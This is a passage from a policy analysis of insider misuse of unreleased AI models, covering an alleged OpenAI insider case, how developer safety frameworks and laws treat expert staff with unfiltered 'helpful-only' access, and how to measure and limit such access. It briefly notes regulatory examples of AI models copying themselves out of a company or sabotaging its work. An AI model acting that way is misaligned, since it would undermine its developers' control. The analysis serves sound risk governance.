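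If the allegation is true, it is an early real example of an insider getting organisational knowledge from a model. The tool was connected to the company's documents, an advantage that an outsider with an equally strong model would not have had. The same could apply to source code. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single store, so dense and complicated that it may have deterred some attackers, but that AI agents can now search that much material. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work separately, with strict access controls.

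The engineer's intentions are disputed. Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with people connected to the Saudi government, and a Saudi royal had tried to recruit him for a new AI company. His lawyers deny that he had any covert ties to the government. The indictment charges him only with intercepting conversations, not with espionage or theft of trade secrets. In November, prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed either offence or acted as a foreign agent, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At a hearing the following week, however, they said they had found trade-secret material on his computer. The judge released him on a $1 million bond, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that prosecutors were trying in early December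 to return him to custody.

As far as anyone has disclosed, neither the Grok incidents nor the OpenAI case involved dangerous capabilities. Nobody has alleged that the people responsible used a helpful-only model or sought a model's help with a weapon or a cyberattack. OpenAI said in October that it had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. The cases therefore can't show whether an expert would succeed more often than a novice with an unreleased model. They are slightly better evidence of how often insiders misuse their access for any purpose, but the known cases are probably an undercount because AI companies decide which incidents to make public.

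## How safety frameworks and laws treat expert users and staff

Developers have to decide how to protect a dangerous model before any insider has misused one. The largest developers publish safety frameworks that set thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. For biological and chemical weapons, these thresholds already depend on who is using the model.

### Whose gain the thresholds count

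Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the known-weapons threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such weapons and use them, with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of such a background. People with that background know more than many of the novices in the trials, but they aren't experts.

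The novel-weapons threshold concerns new weapons that could do as much harm as Covid-19 or more. A model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to making them. Anthropic has in mind a team that is already expert, with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. The model would have to let this team do work for which it would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

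OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* makes a similar distinction. Its High level for biology and chemistry covers models that could give people with a basic technical background enough help to create known threats. Its Critical level covers models that could give an expert enough help to create a highly dangerous new threat, or that could do the whole job themselves if connected to the right equipment. Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* sorts people by resources instead. Its critical capability level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers uplift to people or groups with low to medium resources, so it would include a virologist with little money but might not include a rich novice.

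The table shows which of the thresholds based on expertise apply to each kind of user.

| User | Known weapon | New weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Person with a basic technical background | Anthropic's known-weapons threshold, OpenAI's High level | None |
| Trained specialist working alone | None | OpenAI's Critical level |
| Well-funded team with trained scientists | None | Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold, OpenAI's Critical level |

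No threshold in the table addresses a trained specialist who wants to make a known weapon. This gap matters mainly for staff who use a version without the public product's filters, because those filters stop both undergraduates and virologists from getting help.

A company might find that its new model does little for novices because they can't do the laboratory work. That finding doesn't show how much the model would help a biologist on the staff who can do it. In the five-step example, fixing one weak step helped the expert far more than the novice. A finding that the model can't replace a world-leading specialist doesn't settle the question either, because the model could still save a competent biologist months of work on a known pathogen without designing anything new.

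Anthropic's safeguards have followed the thresholds. According to myportal.gr's *Η Anthropic απέτρεψε απόπειρα χρήσης της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek news article about the company's September 2026 misuse report, the protections on older models such as Claude Opus 4 were mainly meant to keep beginners from reproducing known biological weapons. Anthropic thought those models were far from able to help with dangerous research. It says it can no longer be sure of that with its current models, and it now restricts a wide range of biology questions that have both peaceful and harmful uses. It blocked one request, probably not from a beginner, for help with a grant application for work that could have made the chikungunya virus more harmful.

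### The May 2026 revision

Anthropic changed its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that the earlier wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and that Anthropic called the change a clarification. A Russian news article, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), treats the change as a relaxation, because the threshold used to cover models that significantly help attackers and now covers only those that replace scarce expertise.

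The Russian reading seems closer to the effect of the words, whatever Anthropic intended. A model that made a good team faster or more reliable could have met the earlier wording, but the current wording requires a model that substitutes for the best specialists. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold, although it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That judgement would have been harder to defend under the earlier wording. The revised threshold is also less likely to cover the danger from expert insiders, who could be dangerous with a model that only complements their skills.

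Anthropic's threshold also compares the team's abilities with what it could do in a world that had only the best AI models of 2023, while an insider's advantage depends on what people can do with today's public models. A model could therefore cross the threshold without giving an insider any advantage over a rival company's customers, or fall short of it and still give an insider a large advantage.

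Anthropic's policy has two other thresholds, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for the automation of research. None of the four is specifically about cyberattacks, the form of misuse that best fits the skills of most technical staff. Anthropic says the policy doesn't cover every risk it considers important and that it deals with others elsewhere. OpenAI has High and Critical levels for cybersecurity, but they mostly describe what a model can do with little human direction, so they don't depend on the user's expertise.

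### How the frameworks treat staff

At both of its weapons thresholds, Anthropic recommends that developers show that attackers won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe through "usage of product surfaces" (the apps and interfaces that customers use) or by stealing the weights. Neither route covers an employee who asks an internal helpful-only model about pathogens.

Kwon and Casper explain that companies accept weaker safeguards for internal use partly because they control the environment and the users are employees, not anonymous strangers. Anthropic (2026), on its page about the policy's history, describes similar reasoning for outside partners. In October 2024, it planned to vet partners who needed looser safeguards, for example for safety testing, as a "compensating control". The two criteria were the partner's trustworthiness and the benefits of the work, not how much harm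 the partner could do with the model.

Anthropic takes a more cautious stance on its own staff. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the set of protections it adopted for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. Delaney and colleagues quote the company's February 2026 risk report, which says that sophisticated insiders "remain out of scope for ASL-3" because defending against them would take more investment in security than Anthropic had yet made. In May 2025, the month it first deployed models with its biological filters, Anthropic had widened the policy's explicit exclusion from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

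The ASL-3 security standard does not cover sophisticated insiders. The staff who know most about a company's systems are the most likely to be in that group, so the standard offers the least assurance about them. But it mainly protects model weights from theft, and the sophistication it refers to is skill in computing. A biologist who misuses a helpful-only model that the company gave them for work doesn't have to get past any of those protections.

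The July 2026 policy commits Anthropic to protections at least as strong as ASL-3. At the threshold for automated research, it addresses malicious employees, recommending that even those with "maximal levels of access" not gain much ability to cause a catastrophe. Developers would have to account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than products, and for possible unauthorized changes to a model. They would probably need an internal usage policy and controls strong enough to restrict everyone, including the chief executive and the most privileged engineers.

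This recommendation fits the case of an expert with a helpful-only model better than anything else in the policy, but Anthropic addresses it to the whole industry and writes that it "cannot commit to following" such recommendations on its own. The recommendation also applies only once AI can replace all of a company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. Neither condition measures how much harm an employee could do, and a model could give excellent help with virology long before it could do the work of an AI company's researchers.

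UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it might soon cross the threshold, although it had not yet identified any current model that had done so. In November 2026, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of its safety framework. Techkoll also reports criticism about AI that can build itself, so the activated part may be the one on automated research.

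Anthropic's reporting rules have a similar gap. Anthropic must publish a new analysis if it publicly releases a model much more capable than those it has already assessed for chemical and biological risk. An internal model requires one only if it could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research. An internal model that was far better at biology but no more autonomous would therefore not require an analysis until release, though Anthropic could choose to publish one earlier.

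OpenAI's framework is broader. In a passage that Delaney and colleagues quote, the company writes that safeguards must be robust to "malicious actors (either internal or external)". This includes staff but doesn't distinguish skilled employees from unskilled ones. The April 2025 version also requires safeguards for Critical-level models during development as well as at release, so they can apply while only staff and a few testers have the model. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities. The part of Google DeepMind's framework on internal deployment that Delaney and colleagues cite covers models that undermine human control, not employees who misuse them.

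### What the laws require

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, share most of their text. Both require developers of the most powerful models to explain publicly how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. The developers must also send regulators a summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

SB 53 counts a model's "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon as a source of catastrophic risk. The phrase describes the quality of the help, so the law covers help for both novices and experts. Developers must also describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by people inside or outside the company.

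Neither law sets a minimum standard. Delaney and colleagues explain that a company has to describe its practices and then follow its own description. Kwon and Casper note that the laws apply some duties to models that a company uses "extensively" inside but don't define the word. They also note that regulators get summaries without the underlying test data and have no independent way to check them. The California law protects some employees who report dangers, which supports the part of the trusted-insider argument that relies on staff speaking up. The New York law had no such protection when Kwon and Casper compared the two in January 2026.

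The EU's AI Act doesn't specify whether its rules for general-purpose models cover internal use. The accompanying Code of Practice, which binds only companies that sign it, counts a company's own use of a model as use and requires signatories to "protect against insider threats". Its examples are models that copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its work, so even here the typical insider seems to be an AI model. Kwon and Casper add that the code requires a detailed report on a model when a company puts it on the market, but relies mainly on a general safety framework for internal systems.

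All these rules leave developers a lot of discretion, so a company can decide whether to report how much a model helps a specialist on its staff. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, has criticised how Anthropic uses that discretion. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin says the company created a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance that contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, the company's commitments about internal use are mostly in its voluntary policy, which regulators may have no legal way to enforce.

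### Measuring an expert's gain

Delaney and colleagues recommend the most direct test, a controlled experiment comparing the results experts get using internal models with those they get using public ones. They acknowledge that their advice on insiders goes beyond what developers do now.

Such an experiment would help a company decide whose access to restrict. If experts did no better with the internal model than with the best public one, limiting its use would do little to prevent misuse. If experts gained a lot and novices almost nothing, the company should focus its restrictions on the few staff with training in the relevant field. If both groups gained a lot, the company would have to restrict access for everyone.

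The comparison depends on which version of the model the company tests. If its experts use a model that refuses dangerous requests, the company learns only what they could do as customers. Delaney and colleagues treat a helpful-only version, which does not refuse such requests, as needing its own assessment if it poses a higher risk than anything the developer has released, even when the underlying model is already public.

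One obstacle is that laboratory trials are slow. Delaney and colleagues want a full update within 14 days when a new model invalidates a developer's argument for safety, but Hong and colleagues' trial took eight weeks, longer than Mythos Preview was used internally before its announcement. Delaney and colleagues therefore suggest running such trials only after large advances and relying on written tests and earlier results in between. Written tests are quick, but they stop being informative once models do well on all of them. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of its unreleased "Model 2" than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted by Axios. Kwon and Casper also point out that companies can change internal systems continuously, so a trial might describe a version that staff no longer use.

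Trials with experts also give dangerous access to the people whose access is in question. A trial large enough to detect a rise in the chance of success from 20 to 30 per cent would give about 290 biologists access to the helpful-only model, perhaps many more than the company would otherwise allow. A trial that scored written plans would need fewer people, but it wouldn't show whether the plans worked.

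The company could reduce this danger by setting tasks about harmless organisms that require the same skills, or by dividing a dangerous task so that no participant sees all of it, as OpenAI did in 2024 by using unrelated biological agents. It could also end each person's access when their session finishes. Each measure makes the trial less like a real attack and its result less certain. Giving access to the best specialists may add less danger than it seems to, because they already know much of what the model can provide, and a competent biologist who lacks one important piece of knowledge is a bigger worry.

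Without expert testers, a company can't tell whether a model has reached the novel-weapons threshold or write filters that detect dangerous answers. Anthropic wants its own red-teamers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its public reward programme combined. This would improve its safeguards, but it would also create a group of employees who were unusually good at defeating them.

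### Counting and limiting access

Counting the people who can use helpful-only models takes less work than running trials, and any estimate of the risk needs that count. The counts that Delaney and colleagues ask for would be more useful if they included each person's field of training, because 40 people with helpful-only access pose a different biological risk if 30 are virologists than if all are programmers.

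Anthropic's contractor episode shows how a count of people with unfiltered access can go wrong. A list of approved staff would have left out the 50,000 contractors who had access without the biological filters, and a count based on the logs would have missed them too because logging was off. An accurate count has to start from what each account can do. The Next Web reports that most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, so they could have asked anything.

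Regulators would also need a way to check the numbers. Kwon and Casper contrast AI with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it arrives.

Granting access by need would reduce the number of people who have it. Anthropic's October 2024 security plans, which it described as non-binding, included role-based permissions and tools that let researchers work without direct access to the model weights. Anyone who needed the weights would get temporary access after giving a reason and getting a colleague's approval.

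These limits reduce the number of people with access by more than they reduce the danger, because the people who keep access are the ones who gain most from the model. For example, a company might have 2,000 staff, including 20 laboratory biologists, with the earlier invented gains of 10 percentage points for an expert and 0.3 for a novice. If everyone could use a helpful-only model and each person made one attempt, the model would add about eight successes, two of them by biologists. Restricting the model to the 20 biologists, who need it for testing, would cut the number of people with access by 99 per cent but the added successes by only about 75 per cent. The company could then screen and supervise those 20 much more closely than 2,000.

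Limiting access to staff who need it helps less against cyberattacks, because software engineers are both the main users of a strong coding model and the staff best able to misuse it for hacking. A company can still withhold the helpful-only version from most of them and use filters to block the most dangerous requests, though this hinders some legitimate security work.

Openness inside a company can conflict with these limits. Anthropic promises to share its complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, and lightly redacted versions with all staff who have regular clearance. Employees who know the facts can then object if the company misleads the public, but the reports also describe safeguards and how well they work, which could help a malicious employee. A company could share its findings about the model widely but restrict details of how it monitors staff.

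Limits on access are hardest to apply to a company's most senior executives. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, then report it to the board and to a separate trust that helps oversee the company. Anthropic recommends that companies in the industry have controls that also bind their chief executives, but someone other than the chief executive would need to be able to enforce them.
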